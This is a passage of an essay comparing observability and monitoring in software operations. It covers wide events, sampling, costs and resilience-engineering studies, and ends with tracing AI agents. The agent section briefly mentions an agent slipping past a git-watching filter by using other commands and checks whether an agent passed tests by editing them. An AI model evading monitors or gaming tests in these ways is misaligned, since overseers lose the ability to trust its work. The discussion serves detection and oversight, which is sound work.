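This calculation works whether or not the selected requests failed. Majors and colleagues write that a computer can detect a spike but only a person can decide whether it was good or bad. Majors also describes the typical question of observability 2.0 without mentioning failure. The engineer picks something of interest and asks how it differs from everything else.

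Customer 48213's order went through even though the first stock lookup timed out. The shop could compare all the orders that recovered from such a timeout with those that failed after one. If the second lookup went to a different server in 90% of the recovered orders but only 20% of the failed ones, the engineers might suspect that retries work more often on a different server.

In the context post, Majors imagines a similar search at a credit card company that tries out a code change on a few employees. Their payments all succeed. An engineer then selects the requests that ran the new version, perhaps a few dozen a day among billions, and finds that some are slower than requests that ran the old one. The engineer groups the selected requests further, finds that the new code runs many small database queries where one would do, and fixes this before the change reaches ordinary customers.

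The engineer in this story knows which version to select. Majors acknowledges that this knowledge matters, and that without it an anomaly has to be fairly large before anyone can find it. The engineer therefore still needs a good question, but detailed events make it possible to think of that question after the payments have happened.

### What sampling does to ordinary successes

The search also fails if the company has thrown those few dozen records away. A very large company usually can't keep every event, and Majors and colleagues say it isn't feasible to run an observability system as big as the production system it monitors. Julie's table at Facebook contained about 1 in 10,000 events, and some tables had as few as 1 in a million.

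Sampling still allows good estimates if each row includes its sampling rate, as Scuba's rows do. A row that the system kept at a rate of 1 in 100 has a weight of 100, because it stands for about 100 events. The estimated total is the sum of the weights:

$$\hat{N} = \sum_i w_i$$

In the example with a million requests, suppose the shop keeps all 1,000 failures and 1 in 100 of the 999,000 successes, or about 9,990, for a total of 10,990 rows. Without weights, the failure rate would appear to be 9.1%. Counting each failure once and each kept success 100 times gives an estimated total of 1,000 × 1 + 9,990 × 100 = 1,000,000 requests and a failure rate of 0.1% again. The shop can also still compare the groups, since the estimated share of successes on version 6.2 would typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of the true 9.9%.

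In head sampling, the first service decides whether to keep the trace when the request begins, and passes this decision along with the trace ID. If four services instead each kept 1 in 100 of their spans independently, only one trace in 100 million would be complete. Head sampling uses few resources, but it cannot take the outcome into account because the request has not finished. Honeycomb's *The Engineer's Guide to Managing Data Volumes* advises against it where errors are rare.

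Tail sampling decides which spans to keep after the request has finished. A separate program holds all the spans in a buffer until then, which takes more memory and computing but means it can keep every failure and most slow requests. A typical rule, similar to one in the 2022 book's sample code, keeps every error, one in five slow requests and one in a thousand of the rest. The advice is still current, since Majors lists sampling among the few topics for which the new edition reuses old material in *Martin Fowler told me the second edition should be shorter*.

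Rules like this keep ordinary successes mainly for comparison with failures. Majors and colleagues say that most events are successful and nearly identical, so a representative sample of the successes is enough. Such a sample works for finding out what is unusual about a thousand failures, but much less well for detecting an uncommon way of succeeding.

Suppose 50 successful requests share an interesting pattern, and the shop keeps each ordinary success with a probability of 1 in 100. The chance that at least one record remains is

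$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$$

or a little over 39%. The chance of two or more, which the engineer would need to see that anything repeats, is about 9%. The weighted count is correct on average, but in any particular case it is 0, 100, 200 or more, and never 50. The pattern would have to occur about 300 times for a 95% chance of leaving one record. If the 50 requests had failed, the shop would have kept them all.

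Engineers can reduce this bias with a method that Majors and colleagues describe. It adjusts the sampling rate for each combination of a few chosen fields, such as customer and error code, and keeps a larger share of the combinations that have recently been rare. If one of the fields records whether a stock lookup had to be repeated, the shop will keep most of the orders that recovered from a timeout. But someone has to choose the fields before the events arrive, so engineers still make some of the decisions at write time that wide events were supposed to make unnecessary. The sampling rule will probably discard a success that is unusual in some other respect, because its values in the chosen fields are common.

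In a footnote to the context post, Majors replies that sampling generally drops the least valuable data, while the older approach drops context and fields with many distinct values, which are the most valuable. This is a good answer for someone debugging a failure, but someone who wants to know how work succeeds would not agree that ordinary successes are the least valuable data.

*Survivorship Bias in Observability*, from the rival vendor Splunk, raises a related objection. Even if a sampling rule catches an unusual request, the engineer may lack the surrounding activity and the same customer's normal requests to compare it with. Splunk recommends collecting everything, which a smaller company may be able to do. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that sampling may be unnecessary for a system that produces tens of small traces a second or fewer. The shop handles 1,200 requests a minute, so it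 produces 20 traces a second. How much a larger company should pay for complete records is disputed.

### Fields that nobody recorded

Even with a complete set of events, engineers cannot answer a question about a field that nobody recorded. If the shop's checkout events omit the number of items in the cart, the fault that affects carts with more than forty items looks like scattered failures on version 6.2. An engineer can still find the version, but cannot tell from these events that the failures depend on cart size.

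When a field is missing, the engineer has to ship new code and gather new data. This is a problem for the advocates' definition, which rules out shipping new code. Majors has also ruled out gathering new data.

Advocates reply that engineers should record a lot and start early. Standard libraries can automatically record basic facts, such as a request's endpoint and duration, and engineers add fields that matter to their business, such as the customer ID or cart value. Each field costs little because the system is already writing the row. Majors wants engineers to add these fields while they write the code, then look at the events after release to see whether the code behaves as expected and whether anything else looks strange. This gives the person who knows the code best a chance to notice a missing field before an emergency.

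It is a good reply, though it doesn't fully meet the definition. Designing a wide event is much easier than designing a metric, because the designer only has to foresee that each field might be useful, not which fields an engineer will want to combine. Recording 50 fields makes all 19,600 combinations of three available. But people will still miss some fields. For example, few teams would think to record whether the customer's phone was in battery-saving mode.

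The reply also depends on engineers being able to change the code. Majors accepts that infrastructure teams run a lot of software they didn't write and can't alter, and says separate metrics, logs and traces work fine for them. These teams have to store whatever the software emits.

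## The case that the two terms name one practice

Engineers who run software they cannot change still have to investigate faults that nobody foresaw, usually by searching whatever logs the software writes. They did this long before anyone called it observability. Sceptics argue that monitoring always included finding out afterwards what went wrong, so the new term does little except help sell products.

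Google's 2016 chapter on monitoring supports the view that the two terms name one practice, because it treats monitoring as much more than a set of alerts for known problems. Its reasons to monitor include "ad hoc retrospective analysis (i.e., debugging)", such as finding out what else happened around the time latency rose. They also include comparing groups, for example to see whether queries run faster on one database than on another.

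The Agile Admin (2018), a practitioners' blog, objected to the new usage on different grounds. Its author, who trained as an electrical engineer, defined monitoring as an activity that covers detecting problems, resolving them and improving the system over time. Observability, in the sense control engineers use, is a property of the system. For example, a system that puts every kind of message into one queue is less observable than one with a queue for each kind, because engineers can't easily count the messages of each kind. On this view the two words differ in meaning, but the only practice is monitoring, and no tool can "give you" observability if the system's designers left it out.

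### The rebranding charge

Scout, a monitoring company, quotes a joke that Sridharan overheard and tweeted in July 2017: developers don't like to do monitoring, so it needs a new name to make it "palatable and trendy". Vendors took up the name quickly. CrowdStrike's history of the idea, *Observability (Re)defined*, says that by late 2018 nearly every infrastructure vendor claimed to offer observability or a critical part of it. SolarWinds, which sells monitoring tools, described vendors updating their homepages en masse, and answered the charge of disingenuous rebranding with "yes and no".

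The analyst firm Gartner also renamed its product comparison, from application performance monitoring (APM) to "APM & Observability" and then to the current "Observability Platforms", as a database executive notes in Goldin's *APM and Observability*. In the same collection of interviews, Ed Bailey of Cribl calls current platforms mostly traditional APM "with a better UI". Cribl also sells telemetry tools, so Bailey is criticising companies in its market.

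Majors, the best-known advocate of observability, largely agrees with the sceptics about what vendors did. Majors's *From Cloudwashing to O11ywashing* (2025) describes a "billion dollar market for a meaningless term" and accuses vendors of applying the word "observability" to anything connected with telemetry. But a new label on an old product shows only that this product isn't new, and another product might still do what monitoring could not.

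### Five definitions and one test

One way to test whether observability differs from monitoring is to ask whether a definition of observability excludes anything that a good monitoring team did before 2013. Such a team charted metrics, set alerts, searched its logs after an incident, and may also have traced requests. Twitter had its own tracing system by 2013, and Mancioppi (2021), in *Observability vs. monitoring debate*, points out that tracing was central to most commercial APM tools of the 2010s.

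DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, says observability tools let teams debug by exploring "properties and patterns not defined in advance". AWS's *What's the Difference Between Observability and Monitoring?* assigns the "when and what" of an error to monitoring and the "why and how" to observability, but acknowledges that people often use the terms interchangeably. IBM's *Observability vs. monitoring* defines observability as the ability to understand a system's internal state from its outputs, without extra testing or coding. An adviser at Splunk told Goldin that observability combines kinds of monitoring that used to be separate.

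| Source | What counts as observability | What it excludes from practice before 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | exploring patterns nobody defined in advance | fixed charts and alerts, but not searching old logs for a new pattern |
| AWS | finding out why and how an error happened | nothing, since Google's monitoring also asks "what's broken, and why?" |
| IBM | working out internal state without extra testing or coding | adding a log line and waiting, but not reading existing logs |
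| Splunk | joining separate kinds of monitoring | only keeping the tools apart |
| Majors and colleagues | understanding any state, however novel, without new code | on a strict reading, everything |

The sceptics are right in most of these comparisons. Under the first four definitions, searching last week's logs for something unexpected counts as observability, and good teams already did that. The definition by Majors and colleagues is much stricter, but no team today meets it if it is taken literally, because some useful field is always missing. If it is taken as an aim, it excludes teams that had little besides metrics, but not Facebook's engineers, who were using Scuba to answer unplanned questions by 2013.

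Majors later proposed a looser definition in an abstract for a March 2024 conference talk, calling observability "a property of complex systems, just like reliability or performance". That definition excludes nothing, since even a system with three alerts has the property to some degree.

In *Monitoring in the time of Cloud Native*, Sridharan asked, as sceptics do, whether observability is just white-box monitoring by another name. Sridharan answered "not quite", because the two differ in what engineers plan to do with the data and how easily they can do it. But Sridharan also allowed each organisation to decide what counts as monitoring, and some include security audits or the study of how services depend on each other. If every company can define monitoring as it likes, the distinction between the terms is a poor guide to what a given team can do.

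### The three pillars

Observability is often described as having three pillars: metrics, logs and traces. *The Kieker Observability Framework Version 2* (2025), a paper on a monitoring framework, credits the diagram of these pillars to the engineer Peter Bourgon. Honeycomb's *It's Time to Version Observability* (2024) attributes the phrase to a 2018 blog post, but the phrase is older, since Sridharan wrote in 2017 that people heard a lot about the three pillars. Honeycomb's more convincing claim is that the phrase caught on because vendors had metrics, logging and tracing products to sell, and engineers recognised the tools they used every day.

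Critics object that the pillars are types of data, not an ability. Suppose the online shop has all three and its engineers want to know why customer 48213 waited. The metrics show that the average request took just under 202 milliseconds, the inventory log records a timeout without a customer number, and the sampling rule has discarded the trace of that customer's request. The engineers can't find out why the customer waited. A shop with only a complete store of wide events could, so the three pillars are neither sufficient nor necessary for that ability.

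Shkuro calls metrics, logs and traces different ways of extracting sensor data from an application. He would reserve "observability" for a person asking questions that nobody defined beforehand, and use "monitoring" for work that needs no human operator. This distinction is clear, but it also helps the sceptics. A person asking new questions of telemetry is debugging, and Google already counted debugging as a reason to monitor. Shkuro separates the two terms only by giving "monitoring" a narrower meaning than Google does.

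### What it costs to keep every event

The objection about cost applies however the two terms are defined, because a store of events grows with traffic and a metric does not.

In *Are we ready for Observability 2.0?* (2025), a talk at a Grafana event, Laban Eilers, an engineer at the home security company SimpliSafe, imagined a service whose traffic grows tenfold, to 10,000 requests a second. Storing an event for each request then costs $33,000 a month at Honeycomb's list price, ten times as much as before. The service's 100 metric series cost no more than before, and dropping an unneeded label merges them into ten, which cost 80 cents a month at Grafana's list price.

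Eilers calls the case artificial, and it describes a very busy service that produces about 25.9 billion events a month, at a price of about $1.27 per million. At that rate, the online shop, which gets 51.84 million requests a month, would pay about $66 for one wide event per request, or $264 for a span from each of its four services. Real price lists don't scale down so evenly, but a small company would save little by throwing events away, so the cost argument applies mainly to large companies.

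*Mint* (2024) reports that five services at Alibaba produced an average of 7,639 GB of traces a day. Storing all of them at $0.50 per gigabyte would cost an estimated $114,590 a month. The paper proposes a cheaper method, so a high estimate helps its argument.

Storage is only part of the cost. Eilers notes that an application also uses memory, processing time and network capacity to produce spans. Monitoring takes staff time too. According to Google's chapter, a reliability team of 10 to 12 people typically has one member, sometimes two, whose main job is to build and maintain monitoring. In Grafana Labs' *Observability Survey* for 2026, people who ran their own tools were the most likely to name complexity as their biggest concern, while customers of hosted services were the most likely to name cost.

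No independent body seems to publish the share of computing budgets that companies spend on telemetry, and most of the recent figures come from sellers. Elastic, which sells observability software, reports that 97% of organisations have had cost surprises. A survey commissioned by groundcover (2026) found that AI workloads take up to half of observability spending, and the announcement also advertises groundcover's product as far cheaper than older tools. The closest to an outside figure comes from Futurum Group, an analyst firm. *Futurum Research Finds Enterprise Observability Spend Surging in $1M-Plus* (2026) reports that the share of organisations spending under $50,000 fell by more than six percentage points in a year, while the share spending over $1 million doubled. The text of the press release doesn't give either share, so the second could have grown from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%.

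Companies that want to spend less usually start by sampling traces. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) gives 5% as an example of a fixed rate. *Gleaner* (2026) reports that in a test system imitating a train-ticket service, the most common 24.3% of routes through the services accounted for 82.3% of all traces. A random sample therefore consists mostly of near-copies and misses many of the rare routes.

Majors blames the expense on storing the same data several times, and in *How many pillars of observability can you fit on the head of a pin?* calls the number of copies a company's "cost multiplier". Eilers's prices weaken this argument as it applies to metrics, because deleting a copy that costs a few dollars saves almost nothing compared with a bill of $33,000. The argument is stronger for logs and traces, which both grow with traffic and often describe the same requests.

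### SimpliSafe's mixed system

SimpliSafe runs many hundreds of small services. Honeycomb approached the company about replacing everything with traces. Eilers and his colleagues also took advice from people at Grafana, but they thought the available tools weren't ready. SimpliSafe uses all three kinds of telemetry and keeps about one trace in 30.

Sampled traces help its engineers follow requests through the whole system, but they are little use when one particular camera fails to log in or drops a video frame, because the relevant trace has only about a 3% chance of still existing. The engineers look in the logs instead. They would also need every audit log after a security breach. Logs also help where tracing falls short: many components from outside suppliers produce no traces, a crashing program loses the spans it hasn't yet sent, and tasks that last more than a minute or two fit tracing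 badly.

Eilers also sees a benefit in the duplication. A bug in one service can distort the traces from every service after it, and engineers may notice only because the logs and metrics, which they calculate from separate data, don't match the traces. Google likewise recommends separate systems with simple connections between them. Majors's cost multiplier, by contrast, counts the extra copies as pure waste.

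This is evidence against a single store, but not against the ability to ask unplanned questions. Eilers would use wide events for everything if SimpliSafe could afford it, and calls observability 2.0 a "North Star". When SimpliSafe's engineers investigate one camera, they already search detailed records with many distinct values, which they call logs.

Mixed systems are common, though perhaps less so than sceptics suggest. *Survey Surfaces Open Source Observability Gains* reports that 95% of organisations in Grafana's 2025 survey collected metrics, 87% collected logs and 57% collected traces, using eight technologies on average. At least 82% must therefore have collected both metrics and logs. The share collecting all three could be between 39% and 57%, so the survey doesn't establish that most organisations do.

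### Aggregating before storage or at query time

Whatever the practice is called, systems still differ in how they handle data. Honeycomb distinguishes observability 1.0, in which a system adds up or averages events before storing them, from observability 2.0, in which it does so only when an engineer runs a query.

Anyone can test a system for observability by choosing two fields that the program already records but that no chart or alert combines, such as the app version and the number of stock lookups. The test is to find last week's failure rate for every combination of the two without changing any code. A team can do this if it kept the events, but not if it kept only a separate metric for each field.

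Some older practices pass this test. An engineer with complete, structured logs can write a script to count the combinations, and Scuba's users could do the same in under a second. Speed matters because an investigation may take many queries. Twenty queries take 20 seconds at a second each but more than three hours at ten minutes each, and few engineers would follow a vague suspicion for that long. Majors concedes in *On Versioning Observabilities* that the technologies have existed for a long time and customers can get observability 2.0 from vendors of the older kind.

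A company can also pass with some of its data and fail with the rest. SimpliSafe can answer exactly from its logs but only estimate from its sampled traces. Researchers are working on further compromises. *Trace Sampling 2.0* proposes choosing individual spans to keep instead of whole traces, and *Mint* keeps essential information from traces that ordinary sampling would discard. With either method, an engineer might be able to count every request that took a certain route last week but not recover all the details of any one request.

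## The case that telemetry does not amount to understanding

A team that keeps its events can calculate last week's failure rate for any combination of fields it recorded, but someone has to think of the combination and work out what the result means. Resilience engineers, who study how people keep complicated systems such as aircraft and hospitals working, consider this the hard part. In their view, a company can store every event and its engineers can still fail to understand what its software is doing.

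### Seeing what an automated partner will do next

The word "observability" has a separate history in research on automation that works alongside people. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that such automation needs two properties from the start. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods wrote that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with "uncommunicative and uncooperative machine agents".

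In *Data Availability Isn't Observability*, a post for Honeycomb, Hebert quotes a related definition from the same field that includes "the work needed to extract meaning from available data". Hebert thinks software engineers tend to forget that work.

Under the software definition, whether a store of wide events contains the answer doesn't depend on who is looking. In Woods's sense, the same store could make the shop observable to an engineer who has worked on it for five years but not to one who joined on Monday. Woods's sense also includes predicting what the automation will do next. Telemetry records what has already happened, so that prediction takes some knowledge of how the automation behaves.

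An incident at an internet company shows that predicting what a system will do next can matter more than having a record of what it has done. Engineers had changed the instructions for setting up a single test server. Chef, a program that keeps the software on a company's servers up to date, picked up the new instructions and began installing the newest version of the web server Apache on several hundred machines. That version failed to start. Chef staggered the updates at ten-minute intervals, so the site lost its servers gradually, and the engineers had to judge how many it could safely lose while they looked for a fix. They could have counted the failed machines from a perfect log of past updates, but they had to understand how Chef worked to know which machines would fail next.

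Woods now asks the same of AI agents. His December 2025 seminar slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), propose "What's Next" diagrams, which would show what each agent in a group is about to do, given everything else that is going on. So far only custom-made examples exist, and Woods acknowledges that there are no tools for producing them at scale. The slides also summarise a 2025 re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that changes in the automation's settings could be hidden from the crew and that one automated system could obscure the misbehaviour of another. Because the re-analysis covers only flights that went badly, it can't show how often crews read their automation correctly, but it does show that a crew can be unsure what the automation is doing even in a cockpit full of instruments.

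### Cook's line of representation

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and computing, explained the problem in ACM Queue in 2019 with a diagram divided by a horizontal line. The people are above the line, and the code, the servers and the tools that build and release software are below it. The line consists of screens, keyboards and mice, and nobody can see or touch anything below it. Engineers type commands and read the text that programs display in reply. They infer everything else from a mental model, their own idea of what the parts are and how they affect each other.

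The trace of customer 48213's slow checkout shows that the inventory service took 1.90 seconds. An engineer who knows that this service retries after a timeout may read that row and suspect a failed first lookup, while one who doesn't may read the same row and suspect a slow disk.

Kalman's test also depends on a model. Two measurements of the car's position give its speed only if the observer already knows that the speed is constant, which is what the matrix $F$ records. The engineers of an online shop have no $F$, so they have to rely on what they remember and assume about the shop.

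What engineers remember about a system is never complete. Cook quotes "Woods' theorem", which holds that any one person's model of a system rapidly becomes less accurate as the system grows more complex. Cook offers no proof, so the theorem is better treated as a summary of experience. The reasoning is that software changes too quickly for a model of it to be both complete and up to date. The post *dear researchers* (2026), on Lorin Hochstein's reliability blog Surfing Complexity, describes the same difficulty. Dividing services among teams reduces how much each engineer has to understand, but incidents spread across those boundaries.

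The line shows that engineers need a model as well as data, but it leaves open how much better data can improve the model. A doctor also infers a broken bone from an X-ray, usually correctly, and a sharper X-ray helps. Cook appears to accept this, since one of the five reasons Cook gives for engineers being able to keep up at all is that they have more access to the internals of their systems than troubleshooters in any other field.

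### Three problems that engineers contained

The Chef incident comes from SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, a report by a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. About 20 people met in New York in March 2017. Technical teams presented three problems that they had contained before a full outage, and the other teams questioned them. The Ohio State researchers then looked for patterns using process tracing, which uses evidence such as typed commands and chat messages to reconstruct what people looked at, thought and did. The companies could choose any case, and had already reviewed each one themselves.

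In all three cases, the engineers discovered dependencies between parts of their system that they hadn't known about. They first searched broadly for clues and only later formed explanations, several of which they tested and dropped. One participant said the group's skill lay less in having a good model of the system than in updating that model efficiently.

The teams had sophisticated monitoring, including the alerting tool Nagios and a system for searching logs, but under pressure they used basic terminal commands to read the logs directly. SNAFUcatchers report that engineers treated the monitoring tools as indirect or even opaque by comparison, and observe that people usually configure such tools for problems they anticipate. Majors makes a similar complaint about dashboards. The finding is weak evidence about wide-event stores, since the tools named in the report are of the older kind.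 Three cases chosen by the companies also can't show how common the behaviour is.

Recording more can make a failure worse. In one case, a server became so slow that even a simple command took minutes, because Logstash, the program meant to process its log messages, had almost stopped accepting them. The server also ran a tool that recorded every command an engineer typed, partly to provide a timeline for later reviews. This tool tried to write each command to the blocked log and made the command wait until the attempt timed out, so every step in the investigation slowed the server further. The engineers did not consider a downstream fault until late in the response.

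### Half an hour at Etsy

In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Allspaw (2015) studied one outage in much more detail. It happened at Etsy, an online marketplace, on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season. Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers responded. According to *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a summary of the thesis on Adrian Colyer's blog, Allspaw examined the engineers' chat messages, the dashboards and graphs they had opened, the alerts and the times of code changes. Allspaw then interviewed them, using cues from the event to help them recall what they had been thinking.

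| Time | What the engineers knew |
|---|---|
| 1:06 pm | The personalised home page is showing everyone a generic list of popular items |
| 1:18 pm | A request that fills the page's sidebar has become much slower |
| 1:28 pm | Errors from one internal service follow the same pattern as the sidebar's errors |
| 1:32 pm | Those errors all come from requests about one shop, which has closed |
| 1:36 pm | A post on Etsy's blog links to that shop, and the sidebar shows posts from the blog |

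The engineers took the post down and had the sidebar back by 2:15, without its blog section. Etsy normally cached such data to avoid fetching it repeatedly, but it did not cache error replies, so each time anyone loaded the page, the sidebar sent a full request for a shop that no longer existed.

Allspaw identified three rules of thumb that the engineers used for diagnosis. They first looked for a link to a recent change in the software. If they found none, they widened the search to anything they could imagine. Among those possibilities, they picked whichever came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent problem or a memorably difficult old one. They discussed five explanations in all, and searched for evidence for or against each one. Under a fourth rule, which concerned repairs, the engineers trusted a colleague's review of their code changes more than automated tests.

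The third rule relies on memory, which telemetry doesn't store, and it can mislead. At 1:24 the team was discussing whether a "featured shop" section of the page was to blame, and it didn't turn to the blog until 1:36. Having the right people also matters. At about 1:40 the team brought in someone who worked on the blog's infrastructure, and they decided to unpublish the post.

This is one outage at one company, and interviews after the event can make a search look more orderly than it was. Maguire's *The Secret Lives of SREs* draws on more evidence, 62 cases of incident response at four organisations, to examine the narrower question of how engineers coordinate, including how they know whom to ask. The evidence for Allspaw's rules of thumb is more limited, although SNAFUcatchers saw similar behaviour at their three companies.

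### Learning from work that goes right

Both studies examine how people succeeded, but they start from something that had gone wrong. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, has argued for starting from everyday work. He calls the usual approach Safety-I, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong and people learn mainly from accidents. In his alternative, Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, and people also learn from operations that succeed, such as the other 9,999 when one in 10,000 fails.

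Hollnagel's reason is that success and failure often come from the same behaviour. Instructions never fit every situation, so people adjust what they do, and the adjustments usually work. Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined, how managers and designers suppose people do a job, from work-as-done, how people actually do it. An investigator who studies only accidents will see the adjustments only in the rare cases where they did harm, and may recommend banning something that helps nearly every day.

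During the Etsy outage, for example, engineers twice released a change without waiting for the automated tests to finish. If one of those changes had broken the site, a review would probably have listed that decision among the causes. Because the outage ended within about an hour, the same decision looks like good judgement. To tell whether it was, Etsy would need to know how often its engineers release changes before the tests finish and what usually happens when they do.

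In the Chef incident, the site stayed up partly because the update process on a few servers was also broken, so those machines kept the old, working version of Apache. In work-as-imagined, every server updates itself. If they all had, the site might have gone down completely. An uptime measurement would count those hours as a success without showing that they depended partly on a second fault.

Ryan Kitchens of Netflix brought this way of thinking to reliability engineers in a 2019 SREcon talk called "How Did Things Go Right?" The subtitle was "Learning More from Incidents", so Kitchens, too, was asking the question about days when something had failed. Incidents are convenient to study because they leave chat messages and people expect to be interviewed about them, but choosing them biases the sample toward unusual days.

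Research on ordinary days, when nothing has failed, is scarce. *To Deploy, or Not to Deploy, That is the Question* (DeVita, 2024), another Lund thesis, comes closer. It is a qualitative study of how engineers decide whether to release a change. Web companies release changes hundreds or thousands of times a day, so this is everyday work, but DeVita still introduces the subject through the incidents that releases can cause. Facebook's product specialist "Bob" searched Scuba's data on such a day, but was studying the website's users, not the people who kept it running.

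The gap matters if the engineers' daily work is a large part of why software succeeds. SNAFUcatchers assert that without constant attention, most internet platforms would stop working within weeks and all of them within a year. They give no data for this, and the time would surely vary a lot between systems, but the general point is plausible. An engineer who notices a disk filling up and moves some files prevents an outage, and the telemetry afterwards shows a disk with plenty of space. The telemetry may also include the command that moved the files, but it won't include what made the engineer check the disk.

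### How far exploratory tools answer the objection

Advocates of observability can reply that their tools exist to support this kind of reasoning. An engineer who runs a series of queries, choosing each based on the last result, follows much the same cycle of guess and check that Allspaw observed. The resilience engineers' findings support part of this reply. Engineers widen their search once they have ruled out the obvious causes, and a tool that can group requests by any field makes that much easier.

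Hebert, who works for a company that sells an observability tool, concedes more to the critics than one might expect. Hebert compares telemetry to a painting cut up into a jigsaw. The pieces contain all the information, but someone who has never seen the painting would learn far more from a glance at an outline drawing of it. Engineers who know the code can manage with telemetry because they already know how the system fits together.

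Honeycomb had this trouble with its own system. It had three separate SLOs for receiving customers' data, and many of its measurements were named after functions in the code. A single fault could page the engineers three or more times, and at least once a code change silently broke an SLO. Hebert suggests naming events after what the customer is doing, such as "ingest" for sending data in, and keeping the function's name as an extra field so that no information is lost. Someone who understands the product but not the code could then read the events, and Honeycomb could monitor all incoming data with one SLO.

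Better names help a newcomer, who still has to work out where to look first. In Surfing Complexity's *Whither dashboard design?* (2024), Hochstein says he always wants to be able to query a system the way Honeycomb allows, and always wants to start from a dashboard. He complains that hardly anyone seems to be working on better dashboards, and that the word "dashboard" did not appear in that year's schedule for Monitorama, a monitoring conference. A good dashboard serves as Hebert's outline, because its designer has already decided what matters and how to arrange it. Google's engineers make the same kind of decision when they choose a few signals in advance, so on this point the resilience engineers give some support to the older practice.

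Etsy's outage is a rough test of the advocates' reply. The team took 26 minutes from the first reports to find that the errors concerned one shop, and only four more to get from the shop to the blog post. If each failed request had left an event with a shop number, grouping the failures by that number would have put the closed shop at the top of the list, perhaps within a minute or two. A query could therefore have shortened the longest step in the diagnosis, though probably by less than 26 minutes, since the engineers were also discussing how to limit the damage.

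But the shop number alone would not have identified the cause. A closed shop fits the mistaken theory about the "featured shop" section as well as the correct one about the blog, so the query could have strengthened the wrong explanation. To distinguish the two, the event also needed a field for the section of the page that made the request. The query might then have led straight to the blog section, without anybody having to know, or think to check, that the blog linked to the shop.

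So the reply answers much of the objection as it applies to diagnosis. Exploratory tools shorten the search, provided that engineers recorded the right fields under understandable names. They help much less with the other half of Woods's definition. The engineers in the Chef incident could not have used a fast query over past events to work out which server was about to fail, unless they already knew how Chef chose servers.

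These tools also don't record why people did what they did. Allspaw had the chat messages and a list of the graphs the engineers had opened, but still needed to interview them to learn how they had interpreted what they saw. Someone investigating an AI agent's work has the agent's trace and its stated reasons, which may not be the real ones.

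## The case for tracing AI agents as software is traced

An ordinary program can take only the steps its programmers wrote into the code. An AI agent chooses its next step as it works, and two runs with the same instruction can go differently. Companies that sell telemetry tools, and several groups of researchers, conclude that checks written in advance work poorly for agents. They want engineers to record each run in detail and query the records afterwards.

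Honeycomb (2026) made this argument in May, when it launched features for agents. It said that dashboards break down and "averages lie" when software behaves this way, and that after an agent causes an incident, teams can't reconstruct what it decided or why. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fixed rule that fails. A filter that watches only for git, which developers use to manage versions of their code, will miss an agent that gets a similar result with other commands.

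The argument is stronger against fixed rules about an agent's steps than against fixed checks of its results. A team that tests whether a bug is gone doesn't need to predict how the agent will fix it, just as Ewaschuk's alerts on symptoms don't depend on predicting causes. Fixed limits on time and spending also work whatever route the agent takes. But none of these checks shows how a run reached its result, so an engineer needs a trace to see that.

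### An agent fixes a date-parsing bug

Suppose the online shop reads the date 03/04/2026 as 4 March, while its British customers mean 3 April. A developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent searches the code, finds the function that reads dates and swaps the day and the month. One of the shop's tests then fails, because American customers do write the month first. The agent changes the function again so that it takes the customer's country into account, and all 24 tests pass. With invented numbers, the trace might look like this:

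| Step | Span | Duration | Input tokens | Output tokens | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent date-fixer` | 59.0 s | 33,100 | 1,120 | agent version, session ID |
| 2 | `chat` | 4.0 s | 2,000 | 100 | stopped to call a tool |
| 3 | `execute_tool search_files` | 0.5 s | | | 3 files found |
| 4 | `chat` | 8.0 s | 5,000 | 400 | stopped to call a tool |
| 5 | `execute_tool edit_file` | 0.1 s | | | `dates.py` |
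| 6 | `chat` | 3.0 s | 5,500 | 60 | stopped to call a tool |
| 7 | `execute_tool run_tests` | 15.0 s | | | 23 of 24 passed |
| 8 | `chat` | 7.0 s | 6,400 | 350 | stopped to call a tool |
| 9 | `execute_tool edit_file` | 0.1 s | | | `dates.py` |
| 10 | `chat` | 2.3 s | 6,900 | 60 | stopped to call a tool |
| 11 | `execute_tool run_tests` | 15.0 s | | | 24 of 24 passed |
| 12 | `chat` | 4.0 s | 7,300 | 150 | finished its answer |

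Step 1 is the whole run and the parent of all the other steps. Each `chat` span is one call to the model. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The input grows because each call includes the text of all the earlier steps. The team that runs the agent added its own fields for file names and test counts.

An engineer can use the trace to find out about time, cost and errors:

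1. Why did a small fix take 59 seconds? The two test runs took 30 seconds and the model calls took 28.3.
2. Why did it use so many tokens? The failed first attempt led to two extra model calls, which added roughly 14,000 input tokens.
3. What went wrong along the way? One test failed after the first edit. If the team recorded the test's output, the engineer can see that it concerned American dates.

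The run also went well, and the engineer can ask about that too:

4. How did the agent recover from the failed test? It changed the same file again and reran all the tests.
5. Did it test the version it handed over? Yes, because the second test run began after the last edit.
6. Did it make the tests pass by changing the tests? Apparently not, because both recorded edits were to `dates.py`, which contains no tests.

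Companies mostly advertise tracing as a way to answer questions about time, cost and errors. *Add telemetry to your agent harness*, from the data storage company Snowflake, suggests asking which tools cause delays, which models agents use most, what a typical session costs and how well agents use caching. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a guide for developers who build agents with its software. It covers which tools an agent called, how long each model request took, how many tokens it used and "where failures occurred". The same spans would also help someone study successful runs, but neither document suggests this.

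Common advice about errors could cause a successful run like this one to be recorded as a failure. Honeycomb tells developers to copy the error status of a failed tool call to its parent span. If the team counts the failing test in step 7 as a failed tool call, the whole run gets an error status, although it ended with every test passing, and anyone comparing runs later would find it among the bad ones. To avoid this, the team needs separate fields for whether each tool worked and whether the run achieved its aim.

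### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

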